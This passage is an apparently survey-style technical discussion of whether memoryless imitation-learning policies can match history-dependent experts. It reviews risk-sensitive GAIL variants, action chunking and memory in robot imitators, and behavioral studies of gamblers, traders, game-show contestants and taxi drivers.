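Santara and colleagues tested RAIL on five simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. On the hopper, the average return over the worst tenth of episodes was about 2,700 for the expert, 1,300 for GAIL and 3,700 for RAIL. RAIL therefore made the imitator safer than the expert instead of matching the expert's risk.

RAIL's objective helps explain this. As Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out, it compares the imitator's worst episodes with the expert's average, so the expert's own risk plays no part. Their method, RS-GAIL, applies the same risk measure to both. If C is the total discriminator cost of an episode and

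ρ(C) = [E(C) + λ × CVaR(C)] / (1 + λ),

then RAIL reduces ρ(C_imitator) − E(C_expert), while RS-GAIL reduces ρ(C_imitator) − ρ(C_expert). The number λ sets how much the worst episodes count.

Lacotte and colleagues also note that the simulated bodies in the earlier tests moved deterministically, so all the randomness came from the policies. They therefore added noise to their own four tasks. In CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, one of the two pushes had a random strength a fifth of the time. For the hopper and a two-legged walker, they added noise to the rewards. Each imitator learned from 100 demonstrations. The table shows averages over ten training runs, with costs converted to returns by reversing their sign.

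| Task | Measure | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Average return | 333 | 296 | 315 | 319 |
| | CVaR at 0.3 | 294 | 109 | 163 | 208 |
| Hopper | Average return | 6,096 | 5,428 | 5,638 | 5,622 |
| | CVaR at 0.3 | 5,590 | 4,913 | 5,141 | 5,202 |
| Walker | Average return | 7,651 | 6,542 | 6,894 | 6,921 |
| | CVaR at 0.3 | 6,440 | 5,341 | 6,012 | 6,111 |

On CartPole, GAIL's average return is 11% below the expert's, but its CVaR is 63% below. RS-GAIL narrows these gaps to 4% and 29%. On the hopper and walker, the differences between RAIL and RS-GAIL are well within the margins of error. On the fourth task, controlling a pendulum, every imitator's average cost is more than five times the expert's.

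These gaps come from limited data and imperfect training, not restriction bias. The experts were Markovian, so a stationary imitator could have copied any of them exactly. Lacotte and colleagues define every policy, including the expert's, as a function of the current state alone. For CartPole and the pendulum, they trained the expert with an algorithm that takes CVaR into account but searches only among such policies. They trained the hopper and walker experts without any risk measure, before adding the noise. RAIL's experts also acted on the current state.

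Lacotte and colleagues motivate their method with a theorem that two policies whose occupancy measures are within a Wasserstein distance of δ can still have CVaRs at level c that differ by δ/c or more. If both policies are stationary, the CVaRs are equal when the occupancy measures match exactly, because the occupancy measure then determines the policy. If the expert is history-dependent, the CVaRs may differ even with an exact match, as Lazzati and Metelli's three-stage task shows.

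### Learning a distribution of rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations and looks for a policy that does well under it. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) infers a distribution of rewards for each state and action. For example, running fast might usually earn a high reward but occasionally incur a large penalty.

Their method fits these rewards so that the expert's returns are at least as good as the imitator's at every rank, from the worst episode to the best. Let Q(v) be the return that a fraction v of episodes don't exceed. The method then minimizes

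∫ max(Q_imitator(v) − Q_expert(v), 0) dv, for v from 0 to 1.

This is the part of the Wasserstein distance where the imitator's returns are higher than the expert's. Wu and colleagues also write the loss in terms of cumulative distribution functions, but with the sign reversed. The method estimates the imitator's returns by keeping the states from the demonstrations and replacing only the actions and rewards, so the estimates ignore how the imitator's actions would change later states.

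The imitator then learns to maximize a risk measure, such as CVaR, of its own estimated returns, plus a bonus for randomness. The expert's returns are constant in this step, so they don't affect the optimization. The method therefore learns distributions of rewards and returns, but doesn't directly train the imitator to reproduce the expert's return distribution. The imitator's policy depends only on the current state, not on the accumulated reward, which an agent maximizing CVaR may need.

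Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated bodies with random penalties. A two-legged runner called HalfCheetah had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step it ran too fast. With ten demonstrations, the new method averaged a return of 3,469 on HalfCheetah, compared with 2,828 for behavior cloning and 3,540 for the expert. On the hopper, the figures were 886, 346 and 892. The experts were trained with a risk-averse reinforcement learning algorithm. Algorithms of this kind ordinarily choose actions from the current state alone, so the experts may have been Markovian. If they were, behavior cloning fell short because it had few demonstrations, and the improvement doesn't show that the new method can reduce restriction bias.

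In another test on HalfCheetah, Wu and colleagues replaced the loss above with one that matches only average returns. Performance fell from 1 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the worst variant and 1 is the best. Matching more than the average return clearly helped here, but both variants used Markovian policies.

They also applied the method to 159 sequences of mouse behavior, treating the current movement, such as grooming or sniffing, as the state and the next movement as the action. The average rewards the method inferred correlated with the mice's measured dopamine levels at about 0.3. Mice may well act on more than their latest movement, but comparing rewards with dopamine doesn't show how well a Markovian policy would reproduce whole sequences of movements.

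In the abstract of the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wu and colleagues add that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² training iterations. This result concerns how quickly training converges, not which policies the network can represent. None of these experiments tests Muni and colleagues' argument that risk-sensitive experts may act on history.

### Action chunking carries some memory

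Many robot imitators have a little memory even though their networks receive only the latest camera image. In action chunking, the network predicts the next k actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the network gets a new observation. The fifth action in a chunk is therefore based on an observation from four steps earlier.

The ten-stage task, in which an agent collects or skips a reward of 1 at each stage, shows how this can reduce restriction bias. Suppose the imitator learns the expert's distribution of chunks exactly and carries out each chunk in full. The table gives its Wasserstein distance from each of the two experts described earlier, calculated from the definitions.

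| Actions per chunk | Distance from alternating expert | Distance from repeating expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | 3.77 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.13 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

With two actions per chunk, an imitator of the alternating expert collects exactly one reward in every pair of stages, so its return is always 5. With five actions per chunk, each chunk contains either two or three rewards, and the imitator chooses again at stage 6, so its return can differ from 5. A longer chunk can therefore be worse than a shorter one. For the repeating expert, every increase in chunk length in the table helps, because the imitator has fewer chances to switch.

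Chunking can also prevent an imitator from reacting to events. In Lazzati and Metelli's three-stage task, an imitator whose chunk covers stages 2 and 3 copies the expert perfectly, because the state at stage 2 shows the result of the coin flip. If the chunk covers all three stages, the imitator must choose all its actions before the flip, and the error is 0.5 again.

### Human and scripted demonstrators

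In 2021, Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues compared ordinary behavior cloning with a recurrent version, whose network carries a summary of recent observations from one step to the next. They tested both on a simulated task in which two robot arms pass an object between them. With demonstrations from one skilled human operator, the recurrent network succeeded in about 71% of attempts and the memoryless one in about 17%. The recurrent network's advantage was only about five percentage points when the demonstrations came from reinforcement learning agents.

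The machine demonstrations covered only two simpler tasks, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the demonstrator from that of the task. It therefore doesn't establish that people use memory and machines don't. The machine demonstrations also combined recordings from several stages of each agent's training, and a pool of Markovian policies is usually not Markovian itself.

Zeng and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, changing the demonstrator but keeping the task and the imitator the same. Their imitators were diffusion policies, networks that generate actions by gradually removing random noise. Each took the latest two camera frames as input and predicted 15 actions. The researchers varied how many of these actions the robot carried out before the network received new frames.

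On all four simulated tasks, success rates were highest when the robot carried out several actions at a time if the demonstrators were human, but just one at a time if they were Markovian. Zeng and colleagues then added memory-dependent habits to the Markovian script for a furniture assembly task, such as pausing for a hidden number of steps or repeating an alignment movement up to three times. With these habits added, carrying out several actions at a time again worked better.

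The failures fit this explanation. An imitator that receives only two frames can't determine how long it has paused or how often it has tried to align a part. Some robots hovered over the table leg, repeating movements from the demonstrations, until time ran out.

Longer memory reduced the need for chunking. On the furniture task with 1,000 scripted demonstrations, imitators that received 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in up to 93.2% of attempts. The best imitator that received two frames carried out six actions at a time and succeeded in 90.6%. Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern on two real-robot tasks, shaking a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag. The table shows success rates over 20 attempts.

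| Task | Frames seen | 2 actions at a time | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| | 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Paper slip | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| | 12 | 75% | 65% | 65% |

With so few attempts, the best long-memory result for each task isn't clearly better than the best short-memory one. For the paper slip, the difference is a single success. The reversal between the rows for two and eight frames is more persuasive, because it occurs in both tasks and in the simulations.

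### Benefits of chunking without a demonstrator's memory

Lazzati and colleagues agree that human demonstrators act on history but think this explains only part of chunking's success. When people opened a drawer in one of their simulated tasks, they paused for several steps at the handle before pulling. A memoryless policy can only wait or pull with some probability at each step, as in Laroche and colleagues' process with "continue" and "stop". But across 90 simulated tasks, chunking didn't help noticeably more on tasks where an older image predicted the human's action better than the current one did. On several tasks, it helped a lot even though a memoryless policy predicted the human's actions almost as well.

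The experiments compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses one action at a time based on an observation from a fixed number of steps earlier, and with a variant that chooses the delay at random at every step. Neither alternative commits the robot to a plan. The table gives success rates in percent for the best chunk length or delay.

| Simulated tasks | Memoryless | Chunking | Fixed delay | Random delay |
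|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 varied tasks (Libero-90) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Moving a can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Passing an object between arms | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Hanging a tool | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Random delays do nearly as well as chunking, or better, which suggests that committing to a plan isn't essential. Lazzati and colleagues liken random delays to an ensemble, a group of models that make different mistakes. On the two-arm task, an actual ensemble of separately trained chunking networks raised the success rate from 12.6% to 41.5%. Because all these networks learned from the same demonstrations, much of the original failure was unrelated to whether the policy could represent the human's memory.

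Compounding error is another part of the explanation. A small mistake takes the robot to a state that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to make a larger one. An observation from several steps earlier is less affected by recent mistakes, so it may be a better guide. Lazzati and colleagues prove that in some smooth, deterministic tasks, a memoryless imitator's loss can grow like 2^H, even if the demonstrator is Markovian. With chunks or delays of k steps, the growth is at most of order (k + 1)^(H/k) if the imitator predicts the demonstrator's actions well that far ahead. For H = 100 and k = 10, these are about 10³⁰ and 3 × 10¹⁰. These are worst cases, but they show that using the past can help even when the demonstrator ignores it.

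Zeng and colleagues consider compounding error less important. Three times, they collected corrections from the expert at points where the imitator was going wrong and retrained it. Its basic skills improved, but the hovering and repeated alignment remained. The amount of data may explain some of the disagreement. With only 100 demonstrations of Zeng and colleagues' furniture task, even an imitator of the Markovian script did best when it carried out four actions at a time, but this advantage disappeared with 200. Lazzati and colleagues had 50 demonstrations for each of their 90 tasks.

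Control frequency may matter too. Lazzati and colleagues mostly used 15 to 20 actions per second, but at 50 to 60, delayed policies no longer matched chunking. People adjust visually guided movements only about 2 to 10 times a second, so at high frequencies successive recorded actions belong to the same human decision.

### What success rates can reveal

These robot studies mostly count successes and failures, which can't reveal restriction bias when the recorded state and stage determine success. A lower success rate than the human's therefore points to an unrecorded part of the state, a missing stage number or errors in what the network learned. The hovering robots may be held back mainly by lacking a measure of elapsed time.

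Recording completion times wouldn't reveal restriction bias either, because a robot finishes a task only once. An experiment would need a return that adds up over the episode, such as the total force on a fragile object. A person who has already pressed hard might press more gently afterwards. If breakage depends on the total force, a Markovian imitator could apply the same average force as the person at every stage but break the object more often.

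### Tasks that can't be done without memory

In some tasks, the current observation isn't enough even for a good success rate. *Chronos* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that picks up a cup, inspects it and puts it back. The scene looks almost the same before and after, but the robot should do different things next. The system, also called Chronos, keeps a memory of the whole episode by passing every observation through a recurrent network.

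Chronos was tested on RMBench, a set of simulated tasks designed to require memory, with 50 demonstrations and 100 attempts per task. It succeeded in 73.6% of attempts on average, compared with 50.8% for Mem-0, a much larger robot model with its own memory modules, and 11.2% for π0.5, a large model that acts on the present observation. In one task, the robot moves a block to the center, presses a button and returns the block to its original pad. Chronos succeeded 98% of the time on this task, and π0.5 succeeded 11% of the time. On three real tasks that required memory, the success rates were 72% for Chronos and 0% for π0.5.

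Such large differences leave little doubt that memory matters in these tasks, but they don't measure its effect precisely. Zhou and colleagues took the RMBench results for other systems from published reports, so training and sensors may differ. The way Chronos generates movements also affects its success rate. On a task in which two arms insert a peg, versions with the same memory but different action generators succeeded in 66% to 90% of attempts.

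Memoryless policies fail here because whether the block is on the right pad depends on where it started, which the current scene doesn't show. As with the brackets that had to match earlier ones, the occupancy theorem therefore doesn't guarantee even the correct average return, so these failures also differ from restriction bias. A Markovian policy could do the task if the recorded state included the original pad and the current step.

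### When networks copy their own last action

Giving a network the history can also make it perform worse. In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described an imitator that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. The brake light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network may learn to brake when the light is on rather than when a pedestrian is ahead. Past actions can mislead a network in the same way. If a driver repeats the previous action in 95% of time steps, a network that always repeats it predicts the recorded actions with 95% accuracy, but a car it controls never starts again after stopping.

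A history-dependent policy can represent the expert's behavior, so this is a problem of learning. A flexible network would learn when the expert changes its action if it had full observations and unlimited data, but with limited data, copying the previous action is an easy rule that removes most of the training loss. Chuan Wen and colleagues (2020) tried to prevent copying by training a second network to detect the previous action in the imitator's internal representation, and training the imitator to remove information about that action unless it also helps predict the next one. The exception matters because copying is sometimes correct, as it is for the repeating expert in the ten-stage task, whose whole rule is to copy its previous action.

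Marcel Torne and colleagues (2025) found the opposite problem in diffusion policies, which often made too little use of the link between past and future actions. Their method, past-token prediction, trains the network to predict the actions it has already taken as well as future ones, so that it has to retain information about the past. To save computing time, they first trained the part that processes images on short histories, then reused its stored outputs to train the rest on long ones. When running, the robot could also generate several candidate plans and choose the one whose predicted past actions best matched those it had taken. Across six simulated and four real tasks, they reported success rates about three times those of earlier diffusion policies with long histories.

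Zeng and colleagues used a similar two-step training method for one of their tasks. For others, they used separate image encoders for recent and older frames, and hid the output of the recent-frame encoder 30% of the time during training so that the network couldn't ignore the older frames. Even so, both real robots did worse with 12 frames than with eight when they carried out two actions at a time. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the extra data that longer histories require. Lazzati and colleagues report poor performance from policies that use the full history, and give the same reason.

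## Field and laboratory studies: whether human experts act on history

Restriction bias matters in practice only if real demonstrators act on what has already happened. Economists and psychologists have looked for this in laboratories, casinos, trading pits, taxis and a game show, mostly by testing whether earlier gains and losses change how people take risks or when they stop working. None of them trained an imitator, so their studies can show that people act on history, but not how large the restriction bias is.

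### Bets after gains and losses

*Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (Thaler and Johnson, 1990) reports two effects from experiments with real money. People took more risk after a gain, as if they were betting with someone else's money (the house money effect). After a loss they usually became more cautious, but they were especially attracted to gambles that offered a chance to win back their losses (the break-even effect). Both effects make choices depend on the running total. Someone trying to break even behaves much like the target-seeking expert described earlier, with the starting amount as the target.

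Later studies reached different conclusions about whether losses make people take more risk or less. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, proposed that people take more risk while a loss exists only on paper and less once they have paid it.

Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated his main experiment with 203 participants. Each received €8 in an envelope and could bet up to €2 in each of four rounds. A bet paid seven times the stake if a die showed the participant's number, and nothing otherwise. After round three, one group handed over their losses or collected their winnings in cash, while the other only saw their balance on a screen. The table shows how much the average bet changed between rounds three and four.

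| Experiment | Earlier outcome | Balance on paper | Settled in cash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imas | Three losses | +23 cents | −15 cents | 38 cents |
| Merkle and colleagues | Three losses | +4 cents | −12 cents | 16 cents |
| Merkle and colleagues | At least one win | +13 cents | −9 cents | 22 cents |

The effect after losses was less than half the size of the original and not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The effects after wins and for all participants together were significant. In two further experiments with 304 participants, Merkle and colleagues replaced the long-shot bet with bets that won at least half the time, and found no significant effect of settling up. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, also found little difference between paper and settled outcomes when people chose gambles with likely small gains and unlikely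 large losses. Those participants took more risk after a gain and less after a loss. The distinction between paper and settled losses therefore resolves some of the conflict, but perhaps only for long shots.

Whether a participant has settled up is also separate information from the running total. In the replication, people whose balance stayed on paper bet an average of €0.82 in the last round after three losses and €0.84 after at least one win. Those who settled up bet €0.68 and €0.64. On average, the final bet depended on whether money had changed hands and hardly at all on whether the participant had won a round. A Markovian imitator could copy that difference if the recorded state included whether the participant had settled up.

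### Traders and gamblers

Coval and Shumway (2005), in *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, found that professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade regularly took above-average risk in the afternoon to recover from morning losses. They were less likely to be acting on private information learned that morning, because they bought at higher prices and sold at lower ones than had prevailed before, and other traders seemed to distinguish these trades from informed ones.

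Alex Frino and colleagues (2008) found the opposite pattern in a similar setting, according to Merkle and colleagues. Suhonen and Saastamoinen (2018), in *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?*, also found the opposite pattern in records of individual horse-race bets. Bettors took more risk after gains, mostly with the money they had just won, and less after losses. They liked to break even but did not necessarily take more risk to do so. By contrast, Merkle and colleagues cite *The effect of paper versus realized losses on subsequent risk-taking*, by Meier, Flepp and colleagues, as field evidence that casino visitors took more risk after losses.

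Whichever pattern is more common, the choices depend on earlier results, and the direction of that dependence affects the kind of error an imitator makes. Suppose two traders each win or lose 1 in the morning with equal probability, and may then make an afternoon bet that wins or loses 2 with equal probability. One bets only after a losing morning, and the other only after a winning one. Both bet on half of all days, so if the recorded state doesn't show the morning's result, they have the same Markovian counterpart.

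| Trader | Returns | Variance | CVaR at 0.25 | Wasserstein distance from counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets after losing | −3 (25%), 1 (75%) | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| Bets after winning | −1 (75%), 3 (25%) | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Counterpart of both | −3 or 3 (12.5% each), −1 or 1 (37.5% each) | 3 | −2 | 0 |

All three break even on average. An imitator of the trader who chases losses has half as many disastrous days as the trader. An imitator of the trader who bets only after winning has disastrous days that the trader never has.

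### A game show with the history on display

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) studied 151 contestants on the Dutch, German and American versions of a television show. A contestant picks one of 26 briefcases, which contain known amounts in an unknown order, and opens the others over up to nine rounds. After each round, a banker offers a sure sum for the contestant's briefcase. The contestant either accepts and leaves or continues.

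Post and colleagues classed contestants as losers if their average remaining prize would be low even after a lucky next pick, and as winners if it would be high even after an unlucky one. In the Dutch show, where the average initial prize was about €400,000, contestants accepted 31% of offers when they were neither, 25% when they were winners and 14% when they were losers, even though the banker offered losers a larger share of the average remaining prize. One of the losers was Frank, whose average remaining prize fell from €102,006 to €2,508 when he opened the last valuable briefcase. Two rounds later he refused a guaranteed €6,000 for an even chance of €10,000 or €10, and won €10.

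This is good evidence that people respond to past luck, but not of restriction bias. The show's scoreboard lists the eliminated prizes as well as the remaining ones, and anyone in the Dutch show with Frank's last two prizes must have eliminated all the same other prizes, in some order. A Markovian policy whose state includes the board can therefore distinguish losers from winners.

For the same reason, a single version of the show can't separate the effects of past luck and the amounts still at stake. Post and colleagues therefore ran two versions of the game in classrooms, one with prizes ten times larger, so that the same sum could be a disappointment in one and a success in the other. They concluded that past luck affected players' choices more than the size of the stakes did.

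The contestant also receives money only once, when play ends. Accumulated reward is zero until then, and bad luck only lowers the contestant's expectations. As shown earlier, a Markovian counterpart matches the whole return distribution in any task with at most one payment per episode. An imitator given the board, the round and the offer would therefore match the contestants' distribution of winnings, even if the contestants also reacted to the order in which the prizes disappeared.

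### Taxi drivers and daily targets

Taxi drivers earn money in many small payments and can often decide when to stop, so their daily earnings are closer to the returns in the theory. Colin Camerer and colleagues (1997) found that New York drivers worked fewer hours on days with higher average hourly earnings. The researchers suggested that drivers stop when they reach an income target, which would mean that they act on accumulated reward.

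Henry Farber disputed this over several papers. *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* argued that the hours already worked should matter much more than the day's income, since one day's earnings hardly change a person's finances. *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008) found that drivers might have a target, but that it varied widely from day to day and most shifts ended before the driver reached it. *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2014), which used records for 2009 to 2013, found that drivers tended to work more when they could earn more, though about a third of day-shift drivers did the opposite.

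*Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (Thakral and Tô, 2021) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting findings, using 5.8 million New York taxi shifts from 2013. Among drivers who had just finished a trip after 8.5 hours of work, 13.2% stopped for the day. A driver who had earned 10% more that day (about $26) was about 3% more likely to stop, but the effect depended strongly on when the money came in. An extra $26 earned in the eighth hour raised the probability of stopping by 10%, to about 14.6%. The increase was 8% for money earned in the seventh hour, 5% in the sixth and 4% in the fifth, and earlier earnings had little or no effect.

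Thakral and Tô explain this with a target that adapts. If a driver earns more than expected, the target rises by about 40% of the excess within an hour and 90% within four hours. A good morning therefore has little effect by the afternoon, and tests for a fixed daily target would find only weak effects, as Farber's did. This could also explain why Steffen Andersen and colleagues found no sign of income targeting when they gave market vendors in India unexpected cash in the morning.

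These effects are modest. Drivers took in about $31 an hour, so an extra $26 in one hour is exceptional, and ten more minutes of work raised the probability of stopping by over 7%. If two equally common histories led to stopping probabilities of 13.2% and 14.6% after each of the 22 trips in a typical shift, the mutual-information bound would limit an imitator's restriction bias to about 5% of the range of possible daily earnings. This is only a rough estimate, because real histories vary more.

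### What an imitator loses by ignoring recency

A driver who responds to recent earnings considers when the money came in as well as the total. If two such drivers have each earned $260, one steadily and the other mostly in the last hour, the second is more likely to stop. An imitator that conditions only on accumulated reward treats them alike, but it can still match the distribution of daily earnings.

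Suppose a driver earns 1 or 2 in each of two hours, with equal probability, and may then work a third hour that pays 1. The driver stops exactly when the second hour paid 2, and so earns 3 or 4 with equal probability. A Markovian imitator whose state omits earnings stops after the second hour half the time. It earns 2 on one day in eight and 5 equally often, and the Wasserstein distance between its return distribution and the driver's is 0.25.

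The reward-tracking imitator continues if the total is 2, stops if it is 4, and stops with probability one half if it is 3. Like the driver, it earns 3 or 4 with equal probability, so the distance between their return distributions is zero. But after a good first hour and a bad second one, it stops half the time, whereas the driver never stops then. A taxi company that wanted to predict when drivers stop work would need an imitator that also tracks recent earnings.

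### Is it history or location?

An apparent response to past earnings may be a response to something else that the earnings indicate. Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Dependence*, argue this for New York taxis, using 27.8 million trips from the summer of 2012. Long trips out of Manhattan pay well but leave the driver where passengers are scarce. A trip to Queens raised a driver's hourly earnings by about $11 during the trip, from a baseline of about $39, and lowered them by about $10 during the next search and trip. A driver who stops after such a fare may be responding to the low earnings expected next, not to the money already earned.

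Buchholz and colleagues also explain why Camerer and colleagues found shorter hours on well-paid days. Drivers seem to take more breaks as a shift goes on, so long shifts have lower average hourly earnings even if pay has no effect on when drivers stop. When Buchholz and colleagues repeated the original analysis on newer data, 1% higher hourly earnings was associated with 0.68% fewer hours. The decrease shrank to 0.37% when they excluded waits longer than 30 minutes, and became a 0.05% increase when they excluded waits longer than 10 minutes.

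In their model, the driver values every dollar equally, so past earnings cancel out when the driver compares options, as they do for any expert who maximizes expected return. The driver's decision still depends on hours worked, location and earnings so far, but earnings matter only because they help predict what comes next. Drivers simulated with this model reproduce both the apparent income targets and the apparent response to recent earnings.

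Thakral and Tô's own estimates support part of this argument. When they adjusted for the neighborhood of the last drop-off, the effect of 10% more daily income fell from 8% to 3%, and the effect of money earned in the eighth hour fell from 16% to 10%. Location therefore explains much of what would otherwise look like memory, but a substantial effect remains.

To explain the remainder, Buchholz and colleagues separated earnings by destination. Eighth-hour earnings from trips to areas with poor prospects made drivers much more likely to stop, while earnings from trips to areas with good prospects made them less likely to. This fits their explanation, but the comparison already adjusted for the drop-off neighborhood. If only location mattered, recent earnings should have had little effect after that adjustment, unless it was too coarse. Seventh-hour earnings from trips to areas with good prospects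 also raised the probability of stopping, which location doesn't easily explain.

The two teams disagree about whether high recent earnings predict higher or lower earnings afterward. Thakral and Tô found that they predict higher earnings in the next hour, after adjusting for time and weather but not location. Both findings could be correct, since demand can stay high throughout a busy evening, but a long trip can leave an individual driver in an area with few passengers.

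*Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* compares Singapore drivers who lose different amounts of income because passengers cancel or fail to appear, and its results support income targeting. These losses depend more on luck than a long fare does, since a long fare is more likely to reflect where the driver has chosen to work. A no-show also takes time and may leave the driver somewhere inconvenient, so the recorded state would have to include the time and the driver's location.

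### When the missing state matters

Adding the missing information to the state can make an expert Markovian, but this helps an imitator only if it receives that information too. If it doesn't, the outcome depends on whether the information affects only the expert's choices or also the environment.

Dupas and Robinson, in *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, studied 257 bicycle taxi drivers in western Kenya and found that many aimed to earn the cash they needed that day. This need affects when a driver stops, but has no obvious effect on how many passengers appear. From the recordings alone, such a driver looks like a history-dependent expert with some extra randomness, so the theory applies unchanged. An imitator that tracks the day's earnings could match their overall distribution, but it wouldn't know on which days the driver needed more cash, so it might stop early on the day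 a school fee was due. Recording the need alone wouldn't make the driver Markovian, because the decision to stop also depends on how much of the need the day's earnings have covered.

Similarly, if people take more risk because earlier winnings have made them richer, their wealth already includes the accumulated reward. An imitator doesn't need memory if the data record wealth, but on this explanation people's choices still depend on the running total.

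Location and private information about demand affect what happens next as well as the driver's choices. If the recordings omit them, an imitator may miss even the average return, as in the earlier example of the courier who listened to traffic reports. If drivers stop after long trips because they are stranded in Queens, an imitator without location data might keep working in Queens and stop in busy parts of Manhattan, earning less on average than the drivers. Fatigue affects only the choices if a tired driver just wants to go home, but it also affects the environment if tiredness makes the driver slower to find passengers.

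Laboratory experiments with dice exclude most of these explanations, since participants know the odds and past rolls don't affect the next one. Imas's design also compares people with the same losses and the same information, so neither wealth nor learning can explain the difference. Taxi records provide much larger samples and cover real work, but unrecorded causes could more easily explain the patterns in them.

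Differences between people can also hide a real effect of history. In Thakral and Tô's data, the day's income had no detectable effect on stopping when they adjusted only for hours worked. The effect appeared once they compared each driver with that driver's own habits, probably because drivers who earn more also tend to work longer. An analyst who pools recordings without identifying the drivers could therefore wrongly conclude that accumulated reward doesn't affect when each driver stops.
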